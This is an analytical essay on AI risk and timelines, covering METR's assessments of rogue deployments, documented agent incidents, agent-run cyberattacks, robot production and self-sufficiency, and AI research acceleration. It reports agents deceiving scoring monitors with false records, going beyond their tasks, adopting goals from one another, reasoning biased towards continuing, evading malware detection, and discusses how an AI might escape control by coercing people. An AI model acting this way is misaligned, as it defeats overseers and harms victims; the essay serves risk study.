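Before any of this became public, METR had examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment without the people in charge knowing. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored the models.

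METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful things agents can do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a serious effort to find it and shut it down would probably have succeeded. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

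The Hugging Face attack began less than four months after the assessment ended, and it broadly fits that description. There are arguments both for and against calling it a rogue deployment. OpenAI had launched all the agents, but for days it didn't know that hundreds of them were working on a project of their own. The operation was large but not robust, and much of it collapsed when one batch of runs stopped.

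METR also keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and engaged in some form of deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if anyone had applied it.

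The Hugging Face agents came closer to defeating such monitoring. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained false records that agents had deliberately inserted. The false records METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people. But the same method may also deceive other monitors, so the reassurance from the list of 44 cases may not last.

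The list is even less useful for estimating how often such incidents happen. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's own safety reports and 18 from METR's tests, so the list mostly reflects which organizations look for incidents and publish them. METR chose the most interesting examples from more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests.

METR acknowledges that any company in its four-company assessment could have withdrawn without the public finding out, up until it approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details. METR needs good relations with them, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. The published assessment is therefore probably somewhat too favourable to the companies, though METR stands by its conclusions.

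In October 2026, METR published another assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

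For a forecast, the reason the risk is low matters more than the conclusion that it is low. Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but models' inability to cause harm offers no protection once they become capable of it. If the length of task agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as recent measurements suggest, it more than doubled between the end of July and early December.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

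Many people object to calling these agents rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. Anthropic's July account gave the objection some support. Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude that there was no internet access and Claude could reasonably have taken what it found for part of the exercise. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents in the British tests what they must not do online.

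Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That is hard to reconcile with what the companies did. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and Google said nothing for weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training of new models, which it says came at significant cost.

The explanation that the agents were simply confused is more plausible, but Anthropic largely withdrew it in September. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that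 the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was a permitted target, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Newer models may therefore be safer in this respect, but these two acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do on the real internet.

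The explanation that agents were only pursuing their assigned goals also fits some cases better than others. It describes Opus 4.7 fairly well, but at Hugging Face it explains only how the incident started. By the end, many agents there were working on goals they had picked up from one another. Their instructions allowed only one way of completing each task, and agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

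The incidents did the same harm whether or not anything had "gone rogue". Fifteen systems ran the package from Mythos 5, regardless of the model's reasoning about simulations, and Hugging Face had to rebuild its compromised machines.

The objection has more force on the question of how often this would happen outside tests. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic tested the filters in its coding product on its three main incidents and found that they would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that everything was simulated.

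The companies got these results in their own tests, after they knew what to look for. The safeguards also protect only people whose agents have them switched on. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

Ordinary use is also more dangerous than a test in one way, because agents in ordinary use are supposed to have an internet connection. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), compares the Hugging Face agents with personal assistants that read email, chat messages and shared documents. Each assistant can also leave text that others will read, as the agents did on their message board. Green argues that these abilities are exactly what a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) needs. Nobody has reported such a worm among personal assistants, so for now this is an argument about what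 is possible.

### Attacks that people direct and agents carry out

So far, agents have done far more damage on people's orders than by accident. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again* reports that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against about 30 companies and governments that September, and that AI automated as much as 80% to 90% of the work.

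Less than a year later, this way of working had spread to every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from government spies to lone criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking operations, agents did much of the work themselves, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

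One group, probably working for Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and Anthropic found that agents had done nearly all the work. By comparison, the most serious damage Anthropic found in its own first three incidents was access to a few hundred rows of one company's data.

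These operations fall just short of the definition of dangerous autonomy because a person still chooses each target, but the remaining human work may not be hard to automate. The Hugging Face agents chose a target that nobody had given them. An agent told only to make money could pick its own victims, perhaps badly, and still find some with weak defences.

In the Russian case, agents also responded to efforts to stop the operation. They checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. If so, they rebuilt it until it escaped detection again, without waiting for a person. The agents were keeping the malware in operation, not themselves, and people supplied the money and the overall plan. But sustained independent operation includes responding to countermeasures, and agents were already doing some of this in 2026.

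Another group stole a key to a victim's paid AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An agent that did the same would not need to copy any weights or rent a powerful server, because the victim would be paying for the model. This route to independence is easier than the one most replication tests examine, but it is fragile because the AI company can cancel the key as soon as somebody notices the theft.

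Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which selected its most notable cases and can see only what people do with its own models. It also has an interest in reporting that it stopped the attackers. In all but one case, which didn't involve hacking, the attackers used Claude models below the Fable and Mythos class, so the report doesn't show what the same people could do with the strongest models. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company can watch them or cut them off, and their victims may never learn that an agent was involved.

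## Robots, vehicles and the agent's dependence on people

The incidents of 2026 did their damage inside computer networks. To cause physical harm, an agent could take over equipment that already runs on a network, get people to act for it, or control robots. Slow progress in robotics, often given as a reason not to worry about physical harm, limits only agents that need robots.

### Machines and people that already exist

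Computers control many of the motors, valves and circuit breakers in power stations, water works and factories. An agent that controls those computers also controls the machinery, which somebody else has already built and installed. In December 2015, human hackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

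To keep a large region without power for weeks, an agent would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or attack again faster than crews could restore power. This is much harder than opening some breakers, but it mostly requires hacking skill, which agents can practise in software. How bad the outage would be depends a lot on whether operators can still run their equipment by hand.

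AI agents could also rely on people for physical work. Bengio argues that an AI could simply pay them, which assumes only that it has money and can write convincing messages. Agents have already tried persuasion. During the British tests, one pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code, but he refused. A more capable agent could also supply expertise that its helpers lack. Rodriguez's interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raises the possibility that superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones, as a step on the way to robots.

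In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss a similar arrangement in which workers wear cameras and earpieces. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, is far more sceptical about robots than Cotra. Yet he thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he doubts people would put up with it. A disaster would require much less cooperation, perhaps from only one employee with the right keys.

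### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the most convincing case of machines acting alone in public. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. They had about 3 of these more serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

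Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that US law requires, and it publishes enough data for outsiders to check them. Its cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the figures don't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. Insurance premiums are separate evidence, since insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. Pony AI, a Chinese operator with 2,768 robotaxis, reports in its stock exchange filing *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) that the premium for its newest cars is about 40% of that for a taxi with a human driver.

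Other totals are harder to compare. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that Baidu's robotaxis drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, but some of those trips may have had a safety driver on board. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, though nearly half of the miles carried no passenger.

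The cars still depend on people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars. The assistants answer questions from the driving software, which can reject their advice, but they don't drive the cars. The Office of Senator Markey, which questioned seven US operators about such assistants, calls their role "important and little-understood". Filling 70 posts around the clock takes roughly 290 people working 40 hours a week, and other staff clean, charge and repair the cars.

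Growth has been slower than in software. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 in February to about 4,000 in October, a doubling time of around 19 months. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would require the fleet to double every six months. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company also wants 8,000 by the end of this year. That would mean doubling the fleet in ten weeks, which would be remarkable after it grew by only a third in eight months.

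An agent might be able to act in the physical world by breaking into a large robotaxi fleet, since the fleet is networked. Taking over a remote assistant's account wouldn't be enough to steer a car, because the car's software can ignore the assistant's advice. Access to the system that sends the cars software updates would be far more dangerous.

### Humanoids, household robots and drones

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, reports that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but most of the robots could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. The robots that do useful work have narrower jobs. Factories buy about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and most of the 33 million wheeled robots built in 2025 were vacuum cleaners.

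Whether humanoids become useful depends largely on general robot-control models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested one such model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms, though not reliably. Its performance improved as it trained on more homes, and with about 100 it came close to a model that had trained in the test homes. This suggests that robots could learn to work in unfamiliar places, but repairing an electrical transformer is much harder than putting dishes in a sink.

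Weapons are an exception to the slow progress, because a drone can do great harm without hands. Automatic defences on warships have selected and shot at incoming missiles since the 1980s. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that attack drones used in Libya could strike without a data link to an operator, although it didn't establish that any had chosen a human target by itself. In Ukraine, a pilot has usually picked the target and software has steered the drone over the last stretch, so it can hit even if jamming cuts the radio link.

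Letting a drone choose its target as well is a smaller technical step than it sounds, if the people who launch it will accept mistakes. An army that wants to spare civilians and its own troops needs very accurate recognition software, but a group that doesn't care can use much worse software. How soon drones select their own targets on a large scale therefore depends partly on whether people allow it. The drones would still need people to build, arm and launch them.

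### Why robots lag behind software

Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel and how hard they press. Video of a person tying a knot, for example, shows where the fingers go but not the forces they apply. According to Clara Collier's summary in her interview with Cotra and Lee, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack even the sensors to collect this data.

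Contact also makes the physics difficult. Lee points out that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, while picking something up without crushing it requires just the right force. This may be why self-driving cars came before robots that handle objects. Driving well mostly means avoiding contact, so a driving simulator can leave out most of the physics of contact, which a simulator for a robot that assembles gearboxes would have to include. Pony AI trains its driving software by trial and error in simulated traffic.

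Mistakes are also harder to recover from in the physical world. A coding agent can run a failing test a hundred times overnight, but a robot that drops a part has to pick it up again, and the part or the robot may be damaged. Robots wear out, too. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. Even if robots broke down only once a week, a million of them would need about 143,000 repairs a day. At two hours each, those repairs would occupy about 36,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

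### How quickly the gap could close

Cotra leans towards the view that humanoid robots are useless because of their control software rather than their bodies. If she is right, they could become useful quickly, since a better control model can be sent to every existing robot as a software update. A fairly direct test is to have a skilled person attempt the job by steering the robot by remote control. If the person succeeds, the body is good enough and the software is the problem. Otherwise, the body has to improve before any model can do the job.

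Some experience supports her side. Denain and Rivière note that software has often made up for limited hardware, and that Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Robots may not need a human sense of touch either. Self-driving cars see less well than people in some ways but also use lidar (distance measurement by laser) and radar, and Collier mentions the argument that infrared and pressure sensors could similarly make up for a robot hand's weaker sense of touch. Lee himself grants that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

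Lee's stronger objection is economic. For most jobs, a simple robot bolted to the floor, with a person bringing it parts, can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, so companies have little reason to pay for the last 10%. He also mentions Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them at a university six years earlier. They worked fine and the company is now far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects reliability, repair and thin profit margins held them back.

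Brooks's argument seems to me weaker than Lee's as a forecast, because it concerns missing data and sensors that people are now trying hard to supply.

Durability testing is harder to speed up than design. An AI can design a better robot elbow joint in an afternoon, but someone still has to run the joint for months to find out when it fails.

### From thousands of robots to hundreds of millions

Suppose that a humanoid able to do most manual jobs did exist. Factories would still have to build it in large numbers. Starting from 16,000 in 2025, annual output has to double log₂(target / 16,000) times to reach a given target. Counting from the middle of 2025 gives these dates:

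| Humanoids built per year | Doublings needed | Doubling every 6 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.0 | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 10 million | 9.3 | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 | Autumn 2034 |
| 100 million | 12.6 | Autumn 2031 | End of 2034 | Early 2038 |
| 300 million | 14.2 | Summer 2032 | Early 2036 | Autumn 2039 |
| 1 billion | 15.9 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2037 | Mid-2041 |

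Denain and Rivière put little trust in the six-month pace because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers don't put the robots to work. They consider four-legged robots, whose production doubles every ten months, a better guide because these have real customers in inspection and security.

A shortage of parts could slow robot production further. The tightest limit is on precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A fairly basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and the world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year. Either supply limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers got every reducer. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could quadruple reducer output by 2030 on present plans, or raise it 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

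In one scenario, demand for humanoid robots surges at the end of 2027, when the world is building about 200,000 a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries, so much of 2028 goes into construction. By the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million a year looks clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Labour is not the main difficulty, because making 10 million a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

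Estimates based on wartime growth are somewhat higher. American fighter plane output grew by 25% a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by 180% a year during it. A roughly similar speed-up in humanoid production would give 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030, but this calculation leaves out the shortage of reducers.

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gets much larger numbers by imagining that car factories switch to making robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. A robot weighs about 80 kg, so if half of that capacity carries over, the factories could make roughly 840 million robots a year. He rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that rate might take under five years. He also expects enough demand, because a $10,000 robot that works nonstop for three years costs about 40 cents an hour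 before maintenance, electricity and computing.

However, weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to build. In *How quickly could robots scale up*, a forum thread about the estimate, a commenter objects that a robot has more different motors and joints than a car. For example, a billion robots of the basic design would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times what the world makes now, and car factories can't supply those just by changing what they assemble.

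Without the car factories, Todd calculates that going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years if the number doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could speed this up by a factor of 2 to 10, cutting the time to between 20 months and eight and a half years. Using robots to build robots would help, but only once there were many capable robots.

### What AI systems would have to maintain

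Millions of robots would not by themselves make AI independent of people. Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human being suddenly died. This asks for slightly more than material self-sufficiency, because the population has to grow as well as survive. It would have to look after at least the following:

- power stations, transmission lines and the fuel or panels that supply them
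- data centres, including their cooling and the replacement of failed parts
- chip production, from mining high-purity quartz and making silicon wafers to etching the chips and building the machines that etch them
- the robots that do all of this work, and the mines and factories behind the robots

Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, proposes measuring progress by how far an industry's output would fall if all the people were taken out of it. In farming it would fall by 100% today, because no tractor or combine harvester runs a farm by itself. Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the first point at which machines alone could produce anything. By this measure, the production of AI hasn't begun to become independent of people, however much of the work machines already do.

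Chips are probably the hardest part. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

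AI systems could go some time without new chips, since existing ones would keep running. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, 36% would be left after 20 years, and if 10% failed each year, 12% would be left. More efficient software could fit more copies on the remaining chips. AI systems would need uninterrupted power and cooling, however, because a data centre that loses either one stops almost at once.

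Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. If the number were 30 million, each working 40 hours a week, about 7 million robots could replace them, provided the robots were as fast as people and never stopped. If the robots worked at half that speed and spent half their time charging or under repair, it would take about 29 million. With a working life of three years, as Todd assumes, the fleet would need between 2.4 and 9.5 million new robots a year to stay the same size.

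Those numbers could be reached in the scenario where demand explodes at the end of 2027. If output grew smoothly from 200,000 a year then to 3 million a year at the end of 2030, and kept growing at the same rate for another year, the world would have built about 8 million humanoids by the end of 2031. If output reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the total would be about 28 million. Both totals are slightly too high because they ignore the wait for new factories. The scenario also requires a robot that can do most manual jobs to exist by the end of 2027, about a year from now, which is harder to achieve than the production numbers. Almost all of the robots would also belong to employers with other uses for them.

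The people an agent depends on would also need to be in the right places. In Lee's example of a mine in Chile, robots do 99% of the work, but somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1%. Across 30 million jobs, 1% is equivalent to 300,000 full-time workers, and the number of people would be higher if each site needed someone for only an hour or two a week.

### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

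In January 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee thinks the chance of this happening within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Much of this disagreement is about what happens once AI is clever enough. Cotra expects companies to automate chips, power and robots at the same time as software, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that the shortage of chip factories is a strong reason to automate them. Lee isn't sure that labor is what limits those factories, and expects companies to stop at 95% to 99% automation because hiring people for the rest is cheaper. On this point, Lee's argument is stronger for the next five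 years. A company that wants more chips has no reason to remove its last few workers, but AI can't be self-sufficient until it no longer needs human workers in any of the industries that supply it.

Cotra also considers a path without ordinary robots, in which superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves from common materials. The calculations about gears and factories would then no longer apply. Lee thinks it might take a different technology that needs decades to develop. There is no trend to extrapolate, so any estimated date depends almost entirely on how much one expects from superintelligence and when AI that does its own research might produce it.

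### What could arrive by the end of 2031

Even without advances in robotics, AI agents could cause large physical effects within five years if they keep improving at hacking or persuasion, if someone orders an attack or an agent pursues one, and if defenders fail to contain the damage. Armed drones that choose their own targets could also become common in that time if armies or armed groups allow it, though people would still launch them.

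If humanoids become useful by about 2028, factories will quite likely be making a million a year by the end of 2031, which would only require output to double each year from today's level. Making ten million a year would require faster growth and many more reducers. Making hundreds of millions would require either that the six-month doubling continue beyond 2031, or that the car industry convert to humanoids and a new reducer industry grow to hundreds of times the size of today's. Neither looks likely in five years.

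To meet their material needs without people by 2031, AI agents would need capable robots almost immediately, very fast production of those robots, and mines, power grids and chip factories that run without any human workers. Each of these is possible on its own, but achieving all three by then would be extraordinary, unless superintelligent AI found a way around most of these requirements.

An AI system trying to escape human control might not have to wait until AI can run without any people. Cotra and Lee agree that the number of people needed to keep AI running could fall a long way before it reaches zero, and Cotra wants somebody to measure that number. While it is in the tens of millions, an AI system needs the cooperation of something like a national economy, but she argues that at a few thousand the system might get by with people it had coerced or who were willing to help.

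## Whether AI research done by AI brings the date forward

AI companies now use agents in the research that produces the next agents, so better agents may speed up that research and lead to still better ones. Most projections of agents' abilities assume that progress will continue at its recent pace. If this feedback is strong, the dates they give are too late.

### How the feedback works

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces a more capable model.

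The last two stages can each weaken the loop. More labour helps little if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, which need processors as well as people. Each improvement also tends to take more effort than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Suppose every improvement makes the research workforce 40% more productive. If each improvement takes 30% more work than the last, each round is about 7% shorter, and after ten rounds improvements come about twice as fast. If each takes 50% more work, each round is about 7% longer, and after ten rounds improvements come about half as fast. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the first few rounds, which is roughly where AI research is now.

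Forecasters often use the superhuman AI researcher as a milestone. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use the best human researchers without AI. Such a system would not necessarily be a dangerous agent, because it might design training runs very well but be unable to pass a bank's identity check, and it might never do anything its operators had forbidden.

AI research done by AI would probably make dangerous agents arrive sooner. A company could set thousands of copies of an agent to work on whatever agents still do badly, such as recovering from mistakes or carrying out a plan over several months. The copies would also be well placed to start a rogue deployment, because they would routinely run large jobs on the company's processors and few people would have time to check what each job was for.

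### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

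METR mainly used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

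METR also guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. The speed-up is the 0.9 by which the new pace exceeds the old one, so the factor due to AI is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, or about 1.7.

The result changes a lot with the inputs:

| Pace relative to before | If AI causes half the speed-up | If AI causes 80% | If AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
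| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.9 |

The pace matters more than the share of the speed-up that AI causes. At a pace of 1.9, AI makes a sizable difference even if it causes only half the speed-up, but at 1.1 it makes little difference even if it causes all of it.

Even a factor of 1.7 surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

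### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra explains that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers directly improve only the algorithms. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three.

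Better algorithms, in turn, require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing).

Without extra computing power, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace requires more and more labour. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps tenfold for researchers at Anthropic today, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

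Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high. Also in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and framing.

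Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the amount of code merged, which is easier to count. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and agents may simply write longer code. This estimate for spring and the tenfold figure for autumn could both be right if uplift grew very fast in between. Or the tenfold figure may be too high, in which case AI caused less of the speed-up than METR thinks.

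### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried to forecast dates that account for this feedback. Its model simulates AI progress as AI takes over more of the research. For most of 2026, its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to achieve because it must also decide which experiments are worth running.

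The model at first relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore switched to a method they preferred, based on coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers). The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus one would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

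That date depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study in February found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. A starting uplift of 1.2 would require 6.6 doublings and delay the Automated Coder by a year, to May 2029.

The group's forecasts got earlier throughout the year. Each date in the table is a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to come before or after it.

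| Forecast made in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Only part of this shift came from new measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to METR's new tasks and to results for newer models. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that alone accounts for about six months of the roughly year-and-a-half shift.

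The November revision was the largest, and METR's assessment was the main reason for it. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They compared several methods:

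| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
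| A toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match METR's figures | February 2027 (median) |

The first four methods don't account for automation speeding up progress further, so their dates may be too late. But the close agreement between the methods should count for less because they share much of their evidence, which comes from about one year of unusually fast progress, mostly at one company. If that year was exceptional, all their dates will be too early.

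The February date is the least convincing. To get it, Lifland and colleagues ran their model with many assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. The February date therefore depends on the real world resembling a few extreme runs, but METR's estimate might be too high or the model might be wrong in some other way. If the chance was 4% beforehand, and METR was five times as likely to report such a figure if the speed-up was real as if it was not, the chance that it is real would be only 17%. If METR was 20 times as likely, the chance would be 45%.

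These percentages are probably too low, since they rely on a model that had just missed a large change. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. They also found that keeping only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because growth in those runs was slower.

Others who accept METR's findings are less confident about 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Davidson thinks the evidence for an accelerating loop "could still go either way".

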